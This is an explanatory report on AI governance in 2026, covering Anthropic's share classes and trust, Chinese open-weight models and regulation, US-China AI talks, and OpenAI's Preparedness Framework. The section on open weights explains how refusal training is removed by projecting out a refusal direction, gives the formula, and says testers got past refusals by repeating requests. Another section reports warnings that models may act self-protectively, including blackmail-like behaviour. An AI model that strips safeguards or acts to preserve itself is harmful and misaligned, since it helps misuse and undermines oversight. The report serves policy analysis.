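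### Five classes of shares

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the SEC on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
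| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up most of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company the founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including elections of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

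A partner that holds Class N shares can sell them but cannot vote them. The shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so neither can use its stake to vote out a director who slows the company down.

The first draft of Anthropic's prospectus had no Class F stock and left control with the trust, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of the seven drafts. A later draft gave the founders their 50.1%, which does not shrink if Anthropic issues more Class A shares.

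### How the founders vote

The founders are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote in Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to vote the whole Class F share. Any four can therefore cast 50.1% of the company's general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

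Suppose outside shareholders propose that Anthropic publish every safety test it runs, and the founders split four to three against the idea. Each founder also owns Class A shares with about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The four opponents would cast 50.1% plus 6.4%, or 56.5%, of the vote, so the proposal would fail even if everyone else supported it.

If the founders deadlocked, perhaps because one abstained and the rest split evenly, the Class F share would vote in proportion to everyone else's votes, so public investors could decide the matter.

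### The seventh director

Anthropic's board has seven seats. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* and Stokel-Walker both say the trust can appoint four of the directors. Anthropic is slightly more guarded on the cover of its prospectus, where it writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors.

HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a rewritten news report, gives a likely reason for that word. The trust alone elects three directors, and shareholders, which in practice means the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The report wrongly gives the founders 51% of the votes instead of 50.1%,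 but thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, also found that one of the trust's seats was "trickier" than the others.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee. That committee can veto the trust's choice of seventh director.

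### When the trust wants to delay a model

If Anthropic had finished a powerful model and the trustees wanted two more months of testing while the founders wanted to release it immediately, the trustees could not order a delay, because their authority is over who sits on the board. They also cannot dismiss Dario Amodei or any other employee, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's 2023 article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. To delay the release, they would need the board to pass a resolution, and they could replace any of their three directly elected directors who refused to support it.

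If the three directors elected by shareholders voted with the founders, the seventh would decide the outcome:

- If the seventh director favoured the delay, the resolution would pass by four votes to three. The same majority could dismiss the chief executive if he ignored it.
- If the seventh director favoured release, the resolution would fail, and the trust could not install a replacement without the nominating committee's consent.
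- If the seat were empty, the vote would be tied at three to three. Under ordinary board rules the resolution would fail, leaving the decision with Amodei and his managers.

The trust therefore needs a sympathetic seventh director in place before a dispute begins. Even the three directors it chose might not vote as it hoped, because directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests. A director the trust chose for her independence could honestly conclude that the model was ready.

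A decision about a release might never reach the board. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on a release. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but KSL's report mentions no such power for Anthropic's.

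### Dissolving the trust

If the founders lost that board vote, they could try to dissolve the trust. According to NPR, that requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. A single founder could therefore block this, although four are enough to control the Class F share in an ordinary vote.

It is unclear who counts towards the shareholder majority. If the Class F share counted, the second condition would mean little, since seven united founders would already have 50.1%. But Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee", and thezvi also concluded that the founders need the employees to overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, may supply the extra votes. Thezvi reports that those votes depend almost entirely on how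 many shares employees have pledged to charity, so those who pledged the most would have the most influence.

Before the listing, Anthropic had different terms for ending the trust. A critic complained in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust on terms the company had not published. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a legal paper that concluded that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. Under the arrangement NPR describes, investors can no longer do so without the founders. That makes the trust considerably safer from Google, Amazon and stock-market investors, though the founders can still threaten it if they act together.

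Class F has no expiry date, but it and Class E disappear once most of the founders have left. Shareholders would then elect the remaining directors without the founders' 50.1%, while the trust would keep its Class T share. Thezvi expects the trust to run the company then, though he considers it better suited to general corporate governance than to AI safety.

KSL reports that the board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer that won every seat as it came up would need two annual meetings to gain a majority, and would also need the Class T share. Under Anthropic's plans for losing that share, its directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

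### Revenue and computing commitments

Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026). The company made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), which cites the amended prospectus of 2 November.

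Over the same nine months Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion, most of which came from accounting adjustments. The company had raised money by selling notes that convert into shares. If an investor buys a note for $100 and the shares double in price, the note may be worth about $200, and Anthropic must record a $100 loss even though it has paid nothing. These adjustments accounted for $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion loss in the first half. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised.

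Thezvi put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion after the October filing. The November amendment gave a total of $895.4 billion for all contractual obligations, the vast majority of which are for computing and infrastructure, according to ABC Color. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals with no fixed amount.

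$895.4 billion is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Most of the cloud contracts run for seven to ten years, so Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay for them. It owes Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Its sales also depend on a few large buyers. Five customers supplied a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*.

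The listing raised a record $81.3 billion, and a separate private placement raised another $26 billion. With that much cash, Anthropic could probably afford to hold back a model for two months, but its owners might dislike the effect on the share price. NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the employees' combined holdings at an estimated $232 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder at least $2 billion on paper and the employees about $23 billion. Because the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, about $400 million of a founder's $2 billion loss would be personal. The other $1.6 billion would reduce future donations, which a founder might also mind.

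### Warnings to investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies develop it irresponsibly, and that its own safeguards may be inadequate. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* (2026) reports two more specific warnings: that Anthropic's models may act as if to preserve themselves, including through behaviour resembling blackmail, and that AI-assisted research may improve the models faster than the company can develop safety measures.

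Anthropic also says openly that it may put other interests ahead of shareholders'. Its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to the copy quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Buyers of Class A shares cannot change the result of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

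These warnings allow Anthropic to make costly choices but don't commit it to any. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors find it harder to sue over a danger they knew about. Thezvi thought the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development unless the whole industry did.

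At the listing, Dario Amodei made a much stronger promise that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure. But a chief executive's speech does not bind the board, and in February Anthropic had removed from its safety policy a written pledge to pause development.

### Can Anthropic put safety before profit?

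Delaware law lets a public benefit corporation give up profit for safety, but leaves its directors to decide how to balance the two. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) explains that Anthropic's directors are safe from liability if they make an informed, disinterested decision that considers all the required interests. That would protect the board whether it delayed a model or released it after weighing the danger. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, are not allowed to consider shareholders' profits when they decide a safety question.

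Outsiders would struggle to challenge either decision. The law requires a report on the public benefit at least every two years but no independent audit. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it.

Anthropic's legal form, a public benefit corporation, helps in a takeover. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, his price was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price. A Delaware judge ruled in 2026 that such companies need not get the highest reasonable price when they are up for sale.

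Anthropic justifies the trust by arguing that directors need some accountability beyond shareholders when their decisions could affect all of society. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted to give directors incentives to balance profit and public benefit "at key junctures". The lawyers who helped design the trust made a similar case in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They were describing their own client, but the concern behind the design is reasonable.

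Anthropic also wanted to avoid a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis at the company.

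*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, an EIN Presswire summary of the paper Fortune covered, argues that people appointed to guard a company's mission can do too much as well as too little. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave independent directors the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would stop licensing its ice cream for sale in Israel. After a long and expensive fight, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell it there, against the directors' wishes. The summary suggests that this kind of risk explains why Anthropic gave its investors a way to dismiss the trustees.

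The case is a fair warning that guardians may be able to defy an owner and still lose. It is less useful for judging Anthropic's trustees, who might face founders who know a dangerous model in detail and have a financial interest in releasing it. Being able to end the trust protects the company if the trustees are foolish, but that power can also be used against them when they are right.

Anthropic has some record of making sacrifices. In April 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and in June it released a version with more safeguards to the public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin had pointed to Anthropic's enormous computing deals, its heavy spending on speeding up AI research and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state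 law. Amodei cited the Mythos delay, strict filters on biology questions and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Thezvi agrees that the company gave up a good deal in Amodei's examples, though he thinks circumstances forced some of the decisions.

None of those examples shows the trust overruling the founders. Gadinis told NPR that the trust and the founders agreed about delaying Mythos, at a time when they felt they were "leading the pack". A delay would be harder to accept if Anthropic were behind a competitor. Tallarita expects investors to pressure the company whenever caution hurts the share price.

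Anthropic's structure is a strong defence against outside investors who want faster releases, but a much weaker one against the founders. If all seven founders stopped caring about safety, the trust would depend on a director they could have blocked and on employees being unwilling to help dissolve it. Frazier calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the founders helped choose the first trustees.

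## Chinese developers and open-weight models

China's leading AI developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so people anywhere can run a model only months behind the American frontier without a company monitoring how they use it. Chinese law regulates in some detail what these companies' chatbots may tell the Chinese public, but it requires far less to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A capability that American or European rules keep from the public may therefore be available within about half a year in a model that anyone can download for free.

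### Six developers and why most publish their weights

The entries for the private companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance) date from 2025.

| Developer | Models | Who owns or controls it | Main source of money | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V series | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng | His hedge fund; cheap access to hosted models | Open |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Public shareholders; senior managers nominate most directors | Online retail, cloud computing | Largest closed, many others open |
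| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Its founders and investors, including Alibaba and Tencent | Investors, subscriptions, hosted models | Open |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM | Founders, investors and, since January 2026, public shareholders in Hong Kong | Sales to businesses and government bodies | Open |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | Its founder, Lei Jun, through shares with extra votes | Phones, appliances, cars | Open |
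| ByteDance | Doubao | Founders, employees and foreign investors | Advertising on Douyin and TikTok | Main models closed, some smaller ones open |

None of the six is a state company, but the state has ways to influence them. Since 2021, for example, a state-backed fund has owned 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary in China, with the right to appoint one of its three directors.

Giving a model away can make commercial sense. A foreign bank that would never send customer records to a server in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model on its own machines. The bank's machines then supply the computing power, which helps a developer that cannot buy enough of Nvidia's best chips. Alibaba can rent cloud servers to people who use its free models, and Z.ai can charge companies for installing and adapting GLM. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only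 a temporary advantage, and that publishing helps DeepSeek attract talented staff.

These reasons weaken once a company has a large audience of its own. ByteDance keeps its main Doubao models closed, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen4-Max. Other Chinese developers may follow if their models become valuable enough to sell, though copies of the models they have already released would remain in circulation.

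### What Chinese law requires

The central rules took effect in August 2023. They apply to generative AI services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, and the main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company launching a chatbot there has to do roughly the following:

1. It tests its training data and the model's answers against an official technical standard.
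2. It submits the results to the provincial branch of the CAC, which examines them and passes the application to the national office. A company that builds on another firm's approved model can use a shorter registration procedure.
3. It files a description of its algorithm within ten working days of launch.
4. Once the service is running, it handles complaints, removes illegal content, corrects the model and reports the matter to the authorities.

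The February 2024 version of the standard listed 31 risks, including incitement to subversion, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones, so a company could not pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. A national standard replaced this version in November 2025.

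Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video. One label must be visible or audible, and another, hidden in the file's metadata, must identify the provider. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and tell viewers what they find.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, promises state support for AI research and computing, and calls for AI ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. But it does not require models to pass any test. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

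Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, followed on 15 July 2026. Under the CAC's draft of December 2025, providers would have to remind users that they were talking to a machine, watch for signs of emotional dependence, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide.

These rules target illegal or politically unwelcome content, deception, misuse of personal data and harm to vulnerable users. The filters for illegal content may also block some dangerous requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. But none of the rules requires a developer to measure whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape its operator's control. Under the 2024 standard, providers were asked to pay attention to models that deceive people or copy themselves, and to misuse for malware or biological weapons, but the standard set no pass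 mark for any of these risks.

The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. The rules therefore largely do not apply to a developer that tests a powerful agent internally or publishes weights only for foreign users.

### Voluntary commitments

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and tell users about the models' limits. They did not promise to set a level of danger at which they would stop. Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the sixteen signatories in Seoul, had already agreed there to set such thresholds.

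China's national AI Safety Governance Framework gives more weight to the worst risks than the binding rules do. The second version, from September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the use of AI to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It recommends grading risks by severity, but developers face no penalty for ignoring the framework.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the closest Chinese equivalent to an American company's safety framework in July 2025, with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework has "yellow lines", which give early warning of a dangerous ability, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. In December 2025, METR compared published frontier safety frameworks and found that twelve companies had one, none of them Chinese.

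Few companies anywhere publish thorough tests for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, examined seven developers in July 2025 and found substantive tests at three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It found none at the two Chinese companies it examined, DeepSeek and Zhipu. That count is old and covers only two of the six developers discussed here, and companies may run tests they do not publish. DeepSeek did report safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, but they mostly measured whether the model would refuse harmful requests rather than how much harm it could help with.

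### What happens to guardrails when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can screen each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the customer. It can also notice a suspicious pattern in an account over several weeks and ban the user.

With an open-weight model, any safeguards run on the user's machine, and the user can choose not to install a filter. The developer never sees the requests, so it has no account to ban, and releasing a safer version does not change the copies people already have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, concludes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

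Refusal training does travel with the weights, because the developer has trained the model itself to decline harmful requests. But users can train it out again with a modest set of examples, or remove it by direct editing. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 how the editing works in thirteen open chat models. As a model processes a request, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, *x*. The researchers averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction *r* associated with refusing. They then removed that component wherever it appeared:

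x′ = x − (r · x) r

The edited models answered most harmful requests and otherwise worked almost normally. Anyone can build the change permanently into the weights without further training.

Often even this is unnecessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reports that the model helped develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and carry out attacks "without pushback".

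Some safeguards can survive release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with text related to biological threats, and their small models resisted 300 million tokens of later training on that subject. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the request. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because finding security flaws takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

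Other protections do not depend on the model. DNA suppliers can screen orders, and cloud companies can refuse customers who use their servers for attacks. The developer can also test a model before publication and keep its weights private if it is dangerous. The decision whether to publish matters most because publication is the only step the developer cannot reverse.

Openness also has advantages for safety. Researchers can examine the weights, and users need not worry that a supplier will change or withdraw a model they rely on. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the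 non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a criminal group can.

### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combined the results of many tests into one score. For each day, it then found the latest date when the leading closed model had not been significantly better than that day's best open model.

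That definition of catching up is generous, because an open model qualifies even if it beats the older closed model in as few as 5% of simulated re-runs of the scoring. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. It scored higher than GPT-5, from the previous August, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty ranges of the Kimi and Gemini scores overlap widely.

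Epoch also thinks its estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers have worked harder to improve results on the public ones. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, which its estimate does not include.

In July 2026, AISI, which looked only at hacking, estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. One of these was a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours.

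The longer tests more closely resemble a real attack, but AISI considers them weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the intruder. AISI warns that its result cannot be used to predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that were unusually large advances in hacking ability.

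Later results suggest that those advances have been hard to match. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models at developing exploits. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of hacking tests, six to seven months behind. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened since July. Half a year is a reasonable working figure for the lag in hacking, but none of these estimates measures the lag in biology.

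### Do rules on closed models buy only a delay?

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January that can break into most company networks, and a law lets only vetted security teams use it. If open developers are six months behind, criminals can download a similar model in July. The law has delayed the danger by six months, and the developer has lost half a year of sales. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Tom Uren, 2026) takes roughly this view of the restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos. Uren cites a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which he reads as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. American developers make a related argument when they cite competition as a reason not to pause.

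A six-month delay can be valuable because defenders with early access to the closed model can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. This works only if the fixes reach users quickly. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already in Firefox's public code, where attackers could use them to locate the flaws, but had not yet reached users. A delay would help less against biological weapons, since developing and distributing a vaccine can take much longer than six months.

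The lag also depends partly on what closed developers do. Developers can train a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If open developers rely on distillation, restricting access to a closed model could also slow their progress, and they would then take longer to match it than the measured lag.

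Also, some accidents can happen only at the frontier. If a company's most advanced agents escape from a test, the harm comes months before anyone else has a comparable model. Rules on how that company runs its tests would be useful even if every model became public half a year later.

Governments might also lengthen the lag by controlling access to chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced processors to China, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports new limits on Chinese companies renting them in other countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chips were "probably many years behind". If he is wrong, the export controls will become less effective as Chinese chips improve.

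Chinese developers have also trained models with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. The model scored nearly as high as GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. Its training compute was below the European and Californian thresholds, so a law with either threshold could fail to cover a similar model. European law also exempts some open models from part of its requirements, and The Next Web reports that a White House framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities so far does not cover open models.

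An agreement with China could in principle cover the developers that these laws don't. The two governments would have to agree that some models are too dangerous to publish, and each would have to stop developers in its own country from publishing them.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. At a summit in Washington later that week, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported.

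The White House called the U.S.-China dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It said both leaders had agreed to use that term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it continued to write "artificial intelligence".

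If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington could use an incident channel to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack. But the governments would first need to learn about the incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

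In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account belonging to China's state broadcaster, wanted the November US-China AI talks to define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control. It also wanted them to settle which incidents each side must report, how fast, and the consequences for failing to report. On the American side, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

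Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI should not authorise a major operation by itself. China's account was vaguer, mentioning risk prevention and human control of AI but no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Bessent's version would extend an existing promise. Neither government has explained how anyone would verify the other's compliance.

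UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session of the dialogue was set for 27 November, again within the trade talks. Three days before that session, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the countries should move on to what developers must do before they release a system. For open-weight models, an agreement could still make a difference at that stage. The incident channel would operate only after something had gone wrong, when nobody could recall the weights. Chan told The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

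## How OpenAI's safety framework handled GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. Under the framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of such a model until it had worked out strong enough safeguards. It paused part of the work for several weeks, wrote stricter security rules, and then released the model with its most advanced hacking abilities available only to vetted users. Whether OpenAI followed the framework depends on the interpretation of one line in it.

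### What a safety framework contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy first published in December 2023, covers three risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI includes a risk only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, defined as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the AI ability that could cause the harm. The harm must have been impossible to cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreversible.

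OpenAI decided in 2025 that persuasion did not meet these criteria and dropped it from the framework. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the company's reasons unconvincing and noted that OpenAI's own o3 model had recommended keeping persuasion at least as a subject of research. OpenAI studies several other dangers without setting thresholds for them, including a model's ability to copy itself and to hide its abilities during tests.

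Each of the three risk areas has two capability thresholds. A model at "High" makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended networks. A model at "Critical" creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, it can reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working exploits, without human help.
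- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when someone gives it only a general goal.

A commentary from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high.

OpenAI first runs automated tests to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have the dangerous ability. One test OpenAI gave Astra has 60 questions on the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, and its indicative threshold is 80%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 63.3% (38 out of 60). OpenAI then counted the questions Astra had declined or only partly answered as correct, because a malicious user might get past those refusals. This raised the score to 90%, above the threshold.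 Astra passed the indicative thresholds on three of the four tests of this kind, and OpenAI classed it as High for biology and chemistry.

Experts can then investigate further. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have them during development. The safeguards must address malicious users, through refusals, monitoring and restricted access. They must also address misalignment, where the model does harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. OpenAI can reduce that risk by monitoring the model's actions or limiting what it can access. In cybersecurity, OpenAI must guard against misalignment even at High if it uses the model widely inside the company.

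OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the competitor. This clause lets OpenAI drop safeguards that no longer reduce the danger, but it also means a careless competitor can lead OpenAI to weaken its protections.

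In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Five companies' frameworks

Developers revise these documents often. The table describes versions from 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

| Developer and version | Risk areas | What happens at the highest levels | Who decides | Use inside the company |
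|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until safeguards meet a Critical standard | The chief executive or his delegate; the board can reverse the decision | Safeguards during development at Critical, and for wide internal use at High in cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Stronger safeguards before release and stronger protection of the weights | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who inform the board and the trust | Protection of the weights applies before release |
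| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control | Review of a written safety case before release | Internal safety councils | Safety case for wide internal use of models that can automate research |
| Meta, February 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | High: no release. Critical: stop development | Senior managers | Only a small team may use the model |
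| xAI, August 2025 | Biological, chemical and cyber misuse; loss of control | The model must pass behaviour tests, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions | Staff responsible for each risk | No separate threshold |

In these versions, OpenAI and Meta each name a level of ability at which development stops. xAI mostly measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so a very capable model can pass if it refuses reliably. xAI therefore learns little about what would happen if someone got around the refusals. Google DeepMind kept manipulation as a category, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped.

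### Who decides at OpenAI

Three bodies handle a release under the Preparedness Framework, in this order:

1. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own managers, reviews the test results and the safeguards and makes a recommendation.
2. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the decision and can accept any risk that remains.
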